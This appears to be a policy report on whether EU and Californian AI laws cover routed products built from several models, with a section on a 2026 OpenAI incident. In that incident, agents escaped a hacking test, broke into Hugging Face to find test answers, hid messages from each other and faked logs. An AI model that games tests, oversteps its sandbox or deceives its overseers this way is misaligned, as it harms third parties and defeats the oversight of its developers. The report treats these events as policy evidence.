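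A provider can try to rebut the presumption with evidence that its model is not among the most advanced. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rule out exempting a model because of the safeguards around it. Anthropic could not take Fable 5 out of the class by pointing out that it routes risky requests to a weaker model. That routing would count as one of the risk-reduction measures that Article 55 requires anyway.

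The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII lists what it must consider, including the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, an earlier question-and-answer page, says that a model below the threshold may pose systemic risk because of its reach, scalability or the scaffolding around it. Designation is therefore a partial capability trigger, but the Commission must designate models one at a time.

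Unlike the duties on models, the duties on systems depend mainly on what the system is used for. From December 2027, a company that sells a tool for screening job applications will have far more duties as a system provider than one that sells a general assistant, even if the assistant runs on a much stronger model. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

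### What counts towards the thresholds

The guidelines set out the interpretation of the Act that the Commission uses in enforcement, so companies have a strong reason to follow them. But they do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers use roughly that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. These criteria are a guide, and exceptions are possible. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it, while a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can be general-purpose if its abilities are unusually broad.

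For the 10^25 threshold, the provider must generally count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, even data that the developer later discards. For example, if a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, 1 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data and 1.5 × 10^24 for fine-tuning, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, just over the threshold. If the synthetic data is publicly accessible, however, the compute used to generate it does not count and the total falls to 9.5 × 10^24.

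Compute used for safety tests does not count toward a model's training total, nor does compute used for experiments that help only by teaching the developer's staff how to train more efficiently. The provider's estimate also needs to be accurate only to within 30%, so a company could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 floating-point operations, which is below the Act's 10^25 threshold, for a model whose true figure was 1.04 × 10^25.

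If a developer merges or averages the weights of several models, the training compute of all of them counts toward the combined model's total. Merging two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each produces a model with at least 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which the Act presumes to have systemic risk. A router that chooses between the same two models leaves their weights separate, so each stays at 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold for that presumption.

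When a small model is distilled from a large one, the small model's developer must count the compute that the large model used to generate non-public training data, but not the compute used to train the large model. A small, cheap component of a routed product can therefore have much of a frontier model's ability while its counted training compute stays well under 10^25 FLOP.

### When several versions are one model

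The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, whatever the provider names the versions. The Commission explains in its FAQ that it could not find a good way to decide which later changes are big enough to create a new model, so it chose a rule that gives companies certainty.

Under this rule, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model, assuming that "the same underlying model" means they share a pretraining run. The rule can also affect the compute count for a product with a fast mode and a reasoning mode. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, makes two copies, and spends another 8 × 10^23 on each, training one to answer quickly and the other to reason at length. Each copy counted separately comes to 9.8 × 10^24, but the two counted as one model come to 1.06 × 10^25 and cross the threshold. The Commission has not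 published an example with two branches, so a company could dispute the addition, but it follows naturally from treating both copies as one model and counting all its training compute.

Distilled models are harder to classify. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it difficult to separate one model from another, and says it therefore reads "model" broadly. But if the small model had its own pretraining run, it would naturally count as a separate model. If the developer instead made it by cutting down the large model's weights, both come from the same run, and the large model's compute counts.

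The grouping also affects when the duties apply. Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. A version released today can still qualify for the later deadline if it comes from the same pretraining run as one of those models. The models in a single routed product can therefore have different deadlines, and outsiders may be unable to tell which deadline applies to each because companies rarely publish the history of their pretraining runs.

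### Changing another company's model

A company that modifies someone else's GPAI model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP, which few companies do.

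The one-third rule leaves a small gap near the threshold. If a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 2 × 10^24 to fine-tune it, the new version's total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the 10^25 threshold. But the fine-tuning used only 22% as much compute as the original training, so the company does not become the provider under the indicative test, and the original developer's model is still below the threshold. This can happen with any model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because adding just under a third takes it over the threshold. The Commission could still hold the company responsible if the model's abilities had changed significantly, since the one-third figure is only a guide.

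If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the limit is fixed at a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not. For the model in the last example, the limit would be about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^24, which is about 90 times lower. Companies that build on a model can therefore take on duties because its developer kept the training compute secret.

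A company that only routes requests does not change any model's weights, so the one-third rule does not make it a model provider, even if its router greatly improves the product.

### How system context enters a model's risk assessment

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, but signatories agree to also consider the architecture of the systems that will contain each model, the other software it will work with and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee them.

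Signatories to the Code must test a model with scaffolding and tools that match its expected use. To predict that use, they must consider the products they plan to build and known products that use similar models. The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes access to tools, the degree of human oversight and interactions with other AI models. Signatories must also update their safety report if a material change in how AI systems use the model undermines the report's conclusions. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for GPAI models.

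A developer that adds a router, a team of agents or much more inference compute may therefore have to reassess the model even if its weights stay the same. Under this standard, OpenAI would need a good justification for its decision not to repeat its safety evaluations for the version of GPT-5 with extra parallel computation.

But this part of the Code applies only if at least one component is a model with systemic risk. It also makes each provider responsible for the risks from its own model, so when a product combines models from several companies, the Code makes none of them responsible for the whole product.

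### The Commission has no published position on routers

As of December 2026, the EU appears to have issued no official statement on how the Act applies to routers or products with several models. The guidelines do not mention them, and the Commission's FAQ has no question about them.

The closest official text is the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, updated in summer 2026. The Commission reasons that an AI agent will typically contain at least one GPAI model and will usually be an AI system because it has an interface. When both are true, the rules for models and for systems both apply. The Commission notes that some people use "agentic AI" for combinations of several agents, but it does not explain whether anyone must assess such a combination as a whole. It describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

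By the same reasoning, the models in a routed product remain models, and the product is a system. This is the most natural reading of the Act, but neither the Commission nor the Court of Justice has confirmed it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over GPAI models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks and take a model off the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Evaluations can take place before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

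The AI Office has started to use these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that in September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the response to such incidents as the first test of the rules. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission still expects to rely mostly on technical discussions and to use its formal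 powers when those fail.

Recalling one model would not necessarily take a routed product off the market, because the operator could remove that model from the pool and send its requests to the others. This would solve the problem if the danger came from that model alone, but not if it came from the way the product combined models.

Authority over the product itself changed on the same day. The 2024 version of Article 75 allowed the AI Office to supervise an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and its underlying GPAI model. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act to make this authority exclusive. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office's authority now also covers cases where the model and the system come from different companies in the same corporate group.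 National authorities still supervise AI in some areas, including certain regulated products, law enforcement, border management and the courts.

The Omnibus thus puts one regulator in charge of both ChatGPT and the models inside it, which should make it easier to investigate how they work together. But it does not require anyone to test the product as a whole. The AI Office can enforce only the duties that already apply to the system, and for a general chatbot these are mostly about transparency and prohibited practices.

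### A developer's router over its own models

A company might train a large model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and a small one with 6 × 10^24, each in its own pretraining run, and sell a chatbot that routes between them. The company would be the provider of both models and of the system.

The company must meet the documentation and copyright duties of Article 53 for each model. This includes the small model, even if users cannot choose it or do not know it exists, because building a GPAI model into a chatbot on the EU market counts as placing the model on the market. The large model also comes under Article 55, so the company must evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The chatbot must comply with the transparency rules and avoid prohibited practices. The high-risk rules will apply only if the company offers the chatbot for one of the listed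 uses. The AI Office supervises all of this except the areas that remain with national authorities.

Article 55 does not require the company to evaluate the small model, and no rule requires a safety test of the router and both models as a single product. If the company follows the Code, it must test the large model in realistic conditions, which should include the way the router uses it. The small model's answers could still go unexamined, even if the router sends most of the harmful requests to that model.

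A pure router leaves a modest gap in testing for dangerous abilities, because routing adds no new abilities and the company has to test its strongest model. The gap is larger if the models work together, although the Code refers to scaffolding and interactions with other models, which gives the AI Office a basis for asking about the combination.

If both models were below 10^25 FLOP, Article 55 would apply to neither of them unless the Commission designated one.

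### A third party's router over models it reaches by API

A company that routes among other developers' models is a downstream provider. The developers remain the providers of their models and have all the duties under Articles 53 to 55. The routing company has the duties of a system provider, which for a general-purpose assistant means the transparency rules and the ban on certain practices. National authorities generally supervise the routing company, while the AI Office supervises the models.

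The developers must give the operator information about what their models can do and how to integrate them. The European Commission lists architecture, parameters, intended tasks and training data among the subjects this information covers. It lists computational resources only in the separate documentation that developers keep for the authorities. An operator therefore has no clear right to know the training compute of the models in its product. It can complain to the AI Office if it believes a developer has broken the rules.

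Training the router will rarely make the operator a GPAI provider. A classifier that only sorts requests performs a narrow task, like the speech transcriber in the Commission's example. An orchestrator that is a capable language model, as in one version of Sakana's Fugu, could be a GPAI model. If the operator trained it from scratch with more than 10^23 FLOP, the operator would probably have the duties in Article 53. If the operator adapted someone else's model, the one-third rule would determine whether it counts as the provider of the adapted model.

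An operator can also become the provider of a model it did not train if it obtains the model outside the EU from a developer that has clearly excluded the EU market, and then uses it in a product sold in the EU. The operator would then have to document the model and, if the model had systemic risk, evaluate it. A firm that adds new models overnight therefore needs to check each model's terms of use first.

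The main gap is that no one has to assess the models in combination. If a product uses one company's model to plan a task and another's to carry it out, both developers may have to consider how their models interact with others, but neither controls the router or can easily test with the other's model. The operator can test the whole product but has no duty to look for systemic risks. Testing each model separately could miss the kind of misuse that Jones and colleagues found with combinations of safe models.

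Courts may still hold the builder of a system responsible after something goes wrong. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese court's conviction of the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, for producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying model because parts of the app had led the model to produce the material. But punishing a company after the harm is different from requiring it to test the product beforehand.

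### A router over open-weight models below the threshold

The largest gap appears when a company downloads several models, each trained with less than 10^25 FLOP of compute, and runs them behind a router on its own servers. The developers are still the models' providers because they first made the models available. Neither hosting copies nor routing between them makes the company a provider.

The developers may have very few duties. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk need only a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. They do not have to give documentation to downstream providers, or appoint a representative in the EU if they are based outside it. Some open-weight models do not qualify for this exemption, for example because their licences forbid commercial use or require large companies to get a separate licence. Their developers have all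 the duties of Article 53, but still none under Article 55.

The operator has the same limited duties as any other provider of a general chatbot. Fine-tuning a model would add to those duties only if it used more than a third of the compute originally used to train the model. If the operator could not find out or estimate that figure, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

Article 55 does not require anyone to evaluate the small models for systemic risk, protect their weights against theft or report serious incidents involving them. Nobody has to assess the product for systemic risk either. For a pure router, this is the same gap the Act leaves for each small model on its own. If the models work together, the Act also does not require anyone to look for abilities that only the combination has.

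The Commission could respond by designating one or more of the models, taking into account their access to tools, their autonomy and their number of users. But the duties would then fall on the developer that released the weights, which may have no connection with the router and no way to change it. The operator would still have no duty to assess the system it had built.

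## California, New York, Illinois and Congress: who and what is covered

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a very large model. These companies have some duties each time they release such a model and others that apply year-round. SB 53 has no separate rules for systems, so a company that only routes requests among other companies' models has no duties under it, however capable its product is. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, but Congress has not.

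### SB 1047: copies combined with other software

California's first attempt came closer to covering combinations of models. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, and to models made by heavily fine-tuning them. It would also have applied to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, certain fine-tuned copies, and any "copy of a covered model that has been combined with other software".

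A router is software, and the bill treated other models as software too. It did not count harm from a covered model combined with "other software, including other models" if the covered model had not materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause that harm. Developers would also have had to explain how their tests assessed the risks of giving a model tools or building it into other software.

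If a developer had sold a product that routed between a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and a small one trained with 10^25, the product's copy of the large model would have been a derivative. The developer could not have released that copy if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. The developer's testing procedure would also have had to address the risks of derivatives in general, including products that other companies might build.

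But the bill would still have covered a combination only if it included at least one large model. A router over ten models, each trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, would have contained no covered model and therefore no derivative. A company that only ran a router would not have been a "developer" under the bill, because it had not trained or heavily fine-tuned a covered model. The duties for a combination would have fallen on the company that trained the large model, even if someone else had built the combination.

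Newsom objected in his veto message that focusing only on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security" (quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). The law he signed a year later kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped coverage of derivatives.

### How SB 53 defines what it covers

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, includes the full text in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law's scope depends on a series of linked definitions.

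A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 2.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model, because the total is 1.05 × 10^26.

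SB 53 mentions neither distillation nor synthetic data, so a small model distilled from a frontier model appears to fall outside the law unless its own training takes it over the threshold. The European Commission's guidelines generally do count synthetic data toward training compute.

A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and has used or intends to use more than 10^26 operations on it. This leaves a gap for companies that build on other people's models. If a company takes an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the result is a frontier model. But the company has used only a fifth of the threshold amount, and the original developer's model was below the threshold. On the most natural reading, neither is a frontier developer, so nobody has duties for the new model.

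A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties apply only to these companies.

SB 53 unusually defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which is very close to the EU AI Act's definition of an AI *system*. A lawyer could therefore argue that a whole routed product is one "model" in California and that the training compute of all its component models counts together. SB 53 also requires a liberal reading that serves its purposes, which would help this argument.

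The rest of the text makes the argument hard to sustain. The compute count covers "the original training run", in the singular, and later changes to "a preceding foundation model". The definition of "deploy" includes making a frontier model available for "combination with other software", which distinguishes the model from the combination. The better reading is that each component model has its own compute count and the router is "other software".

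SB 53 is concerned with very large harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's activities with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
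- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The law excludes harm from a frontier model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. If a frontier model plans an attack that several small models carry out, the frontier model has contributed, so its developer would have to consider that risk if it was foreseeable. The definition does not cover risk from small models alone, however much damage they could do together.

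### Duties for each model and duties for the company

The main duties divide as follows:

| Duty | Who has it | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments | Deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one |
| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | An incident involving one or more of the company's frontier models |
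| Publish, follow and review each year a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | The company's status |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | The company's status |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | The company's status |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers; large ones must also offer an anonymous channel | The company's status |

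A frontier AI framework explains how a company tests for dangerous abilities, chooses safeguards, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers, notes that California sets no particular standards for these documents. But a company must follow its own framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only against large frontier developers.

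Even the duties based on a company's status mostly concern its frontier models. The framework only has to cover those models, so a company can leave out the smaller ones behind its router. The whistleblower rules are broader because they define catastrophic risk in terms of any foundation model, whatever its training compute. A safety employee at a frontier developer who reasonably believes that one of its small models poses such a risk is legally protected if they report it, even though SB 53 did not require the company to test that model.

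Earlier versions of the bill went further. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the bill after the tech industry lobbied.

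### When a change of routing needs a new report

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but does not define the phrase. Each large frontier developer must instead explain in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures.

A company could therefore promise a new report whenever a router or scaffold makes one of its models much more capable, and would then have to keep that promise. It could instead limit the phrase to changes in the weights. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of modifying a model, and the attorney general would struggle to challenge it.

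For a product like the original GPT-5, the developer would need a report for each component model above 10^26 FLOP, but not for the smaller models or the router. Retraining the router would not require a report, even if harmful requests then went to a different model, unless the developer's own framework required one. Adding a new frontier model to the pool would require a report, even if users could not select it by name, because the company would still be making it available for them to use.

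Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one model but have different safeguards, are a harder case. Whether one is a substantially modified version of the other depends largely on the criteria in Anthropic's own framework. A transparency report must describe any generally applicable restrictions on a model's use, so it should reveal at least some of the differences between the two products.

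A company that routes only among other companies' models has no duties under SB 53, even if it earns billions of dollars, because it has not trained a frontier model. The same would be true of a company that sells an orchestrated product, such as Sakana AI with Fugu, unless it trained the orchestrator or another model with more than 10^26 FLOP.

The developers of the models in the pool keep their own duties, which may extend to some combinations. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk can arise from deploying a model, and deployment includes making the model available for combination with other software. A large developer that sells API access to its model therefore has reason to consider what others could foreseeably build with it. But the law lets the developer decide in its framework how thorough that assessment is, and no single company has to test the finished product.

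SB 53 applies to nobody involved if every model behind a router is below 10^26 FLOP and none of the models' developers has trained anything larger. The legislature anticipated part of this problem, acknowledging in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need more legislation.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

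The laws in California, New York and Illinois all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* likewise finds that US states and other countries are converging in how they propose to govern models. It also finds that the most ambitious state bills failed, while more modest ones that reflected existing industry practice became law.

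The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) describes the two later laws as having stronger requirements than California's, but stronger requirements do not necessarily cover more products. If a law applies only to companies that have trained a very large model, stricter deadlines or audits will not extend it to a company that has trained none.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. A small, cheap model that answered most of a routed product's requests could therefore have been covered even if its own training compute was far below 10^26 FLOP. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's SB 53, which has no such clause. Wherever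 New York now follows California's definition, a distilled model is covered only if its own training crosses the threshold.

Under definitions like California's, adding or changing a router also does not create a new frontier model, and running the router does not make a company a frontier developer.

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a House bill, so it imposes no duties unless Congress enacts it. The Next Web reported in August that Congress was deadlocked while the Trump administration was trying to stop states from acting alone.

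A federal law could change what California covers. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, can also let companies comply with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead. When the state reviews its definition of a frontier model, it must align its recommendation with any federal definition, as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress regulated deployed systems, California might therefore have to reconsider its focus on models.

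### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an incident that tested SB 53's reporting rules. The company was internally evaluating its models' hacking ability with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test.

According to KQED, OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not yet released. Most accounts mention two models, though KQED cites a Bloomberg report of three. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

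OpenAI did not have to report any of this to California. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. SB 53 requires a report only if an incident involves a frontier model and is a critical safety incident, and Snow could have meant either requirement.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

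- unauthorized access to, or changes to or theft of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

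OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody appears to have been injured, and the damage was far less than $1 billion. That rules out everything on the list except deception, regardless of how much compute OpenAI had used to train the models.

The case based on deception is stronger. Mission Local reports that an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. SB 53 makes an exception for deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. That reading can be challenged because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff. The state would still have had to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The investigators did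 not publish their findings until late August, after Snow had testified.

The type of harm therefore best explains why the incident was not reportable. The Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every security breach. None of the officials Mission Local quoted gave the models' training compute as a reason. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, did tell the hearing it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. Mission Local took her to mean the thresholds for reporting incidents, although the remark could also apply to compute.

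Lawmakers narrowed this part of the law shortly before passing it. To meet opponents' concerns, they limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

SB 1047 would probably have required a report if at least one of the models met its compute and cost thresholds. Its definition of a safety incident included a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, and a critical failure of the controls on a model. The incident had to increase the risk of a critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered this case.

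SB 53's reporting duty applies to incidents involving "one or more" of a company's frontier models, so the number of models was not the obstacle. A law limited to deployed systems would not have covered this incident either, because OpenAI was running the agents internally and one of the models was unreleased.

California is now suing OpenAI under a different law, the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices regardless of a model's training compute. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit on 16 November (Lecher, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*), alleging that OpenAI knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight and misled the public about it. He wants the court to impose civil penalties and make the company change its practices. Such a lawsuit can apply to any company's model or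 product, but it usually comes after the harm and does not give the state the early warning that SB 53's reports are meant to provide.

### OpenAI's request to strengthen the law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, according to The Next Web. It had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it.

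OpenAI's definition would fit the Hugging Face attack much better than SB 53's does, because it covers conduct that could compromise confidential information, whether or not anyone is injured. SB 53 already requires large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally, but OpenAI's proposal would add continuous monitoring. The proposal would not change which models or companies the law covers, so the law would still not cover a router over models each trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

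Critics saw a commercial motive. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the rules could burden smaller developers and protect established ones. OpenAI had itself warned Newsom a year earlier that early-stage companies often cannot absorb such costs. The objection would be weaker if California required monitoring only of large frontier developers, because companies with less than $500 million in revenue would not have to pay for it. Kimura also accepted that more capable models may need these protections.

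Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode has criticised OpenAI's earlier conduct towards the bill but welcomed this proposal. He argued that many policymakers are still new to the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release.

The request came in the last days of the legislative session. In mid-November, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) still described SB 53 as the only California law of its kind with binding duties on frontier developers.

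### California's November report

On 18 September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI safety rules. The Government Operations Agency consulted four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services, and published the recommendations two months later as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The governor's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), summarises them.

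The press release cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms, and warns that these could become more frequent without strict checks. The report recommends that the state, not the companies, set baseline safety standards, and that independent testers check compliance throughout training, development and deployment. It also calls for broader incident reporting, state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and a power to limit the use of AI to design its successors.

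The baseline standards could apply to many more companies than SB 53 does. The Governor of California refers in one place to standards for "all AI developers" and in another to standards that "all AI companies" must follow. The choice of phrase could matter for routed products, because a company that only routes among other companies' models is plainly an AI company but may not be an AI developer. Lawmakers writing a bill based on the report would have to decide whether it covers such companies.

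The proposed testing and shutdown powers also apply to models. As with a recall under the EU AI Act, shutting down one model would not necessarily stop a routed product that could run on others.

California has taken a first step towards assessing whole products. Governor Newsom's executive order told agencies to speed up two new laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which he describes as covering assessments of both AI systems and AI models. SB 813 creates a class of state-approved organisations to carry out these assessments, so a company could have its router, models and filters tested together. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

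Neither law requires a company to get an audit. Moses explains that an SB 813 assessment can count as evidence if someone later sues the company, but does not settle whether the company is liable. The criteria for approving the organisations are due by 1 May 2027, and the auditors' register starts in 2029.

The recommendations in the November report don't bind companies without further action. New California laws usually take effect the following January. Moses notes that a faster change would require an urgent bill passed by a two-thirds vote, a budget measure, an executive order or emergency powers. Lawmakers have also proposed a narrower bill. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes it as aimed at the five fastest-moving labs.

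### The yearly review of definitions

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the choice of companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

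The California Department of Technology accepted public comments until the end of May 2026. The state's register of official reports lists the first review as due on 1 January (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). The department can only make recommendations, so changing the definitions would need new legislation.

Under SB 53, the department should prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can check, and that let companies know before training or deployment whether the law will apply to them. The department must also consider comparable thresholds elsewhere and the views of companies, academics and the open-source community.

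These criteria make it hard to extend the definition of a frontier model to routed products. A developer can plan a single model's training compute in advance, but a router's operator can change its pool of models overnight and may not know how much compute was used to train them. A definition based on what the whole product can do would avoid that problem, but the operator might not know whether the law applied until it had built and tested the product.

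The department must also make sure that "frontier model" applies to foundation models at the frontier of AI development. If a product made from several smaller models reached that frontier, a definition based only on each model's training compute would exclude it. The department would then have to decide whether to accept that omission to keep the definition easy to check.

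## Could a company use routing to stay under a compute threshold?

In California, a company that sells a powerful routed product has no duties under SB 53 as long as it has never trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. But it would gain little by building a router to stay under the threshold, because a single strong model can stay under it too. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year were below 10^26 FLOP on their own. Better training methods, distillation and longer reasoning can all keep a strong model below the threshold, often at less cost than training several models.

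The argument that routing lets companies avoid regulation depends on four premises:

1. Every component model is below the threshold.
2. The law looks at each model's training compute separately.
3. The product performs as well as a single model above the threshold.
4. Building the product is cheaper or easier than the other ways of staying below the threshold.

Routing would not keep a company under a compute threshold if any component exceeded the threshold or if the law added up the components' compute. If the routed system were less capable than a model above the threshold, the company would escape the law only by selling a weaker product. If other methods cost less, routing might work, but the company would have no reason to choose it.

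### Three models behind one router

Suppose a company trains three models in separate pretraining runs of 3 × 10^25, 4 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It has never trained a larger model. Its chatbot, sold in California and the EU, routes queries among the three.

None of the three is a frontier model under SB 53, since even the largest used only half the threshold compute. Together they used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but on the better reading of SB 53, each model's compute is counted separately. The company is therefore not a frontier developer and has no duties under the law, whatever its revenue.

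Under California's law, the company would have been a frontier developer if it had used the same 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train one model instead of three. This would be true even if that one model were a mixture-of-experts model, whose internal router also sends work to different blocks of weights.

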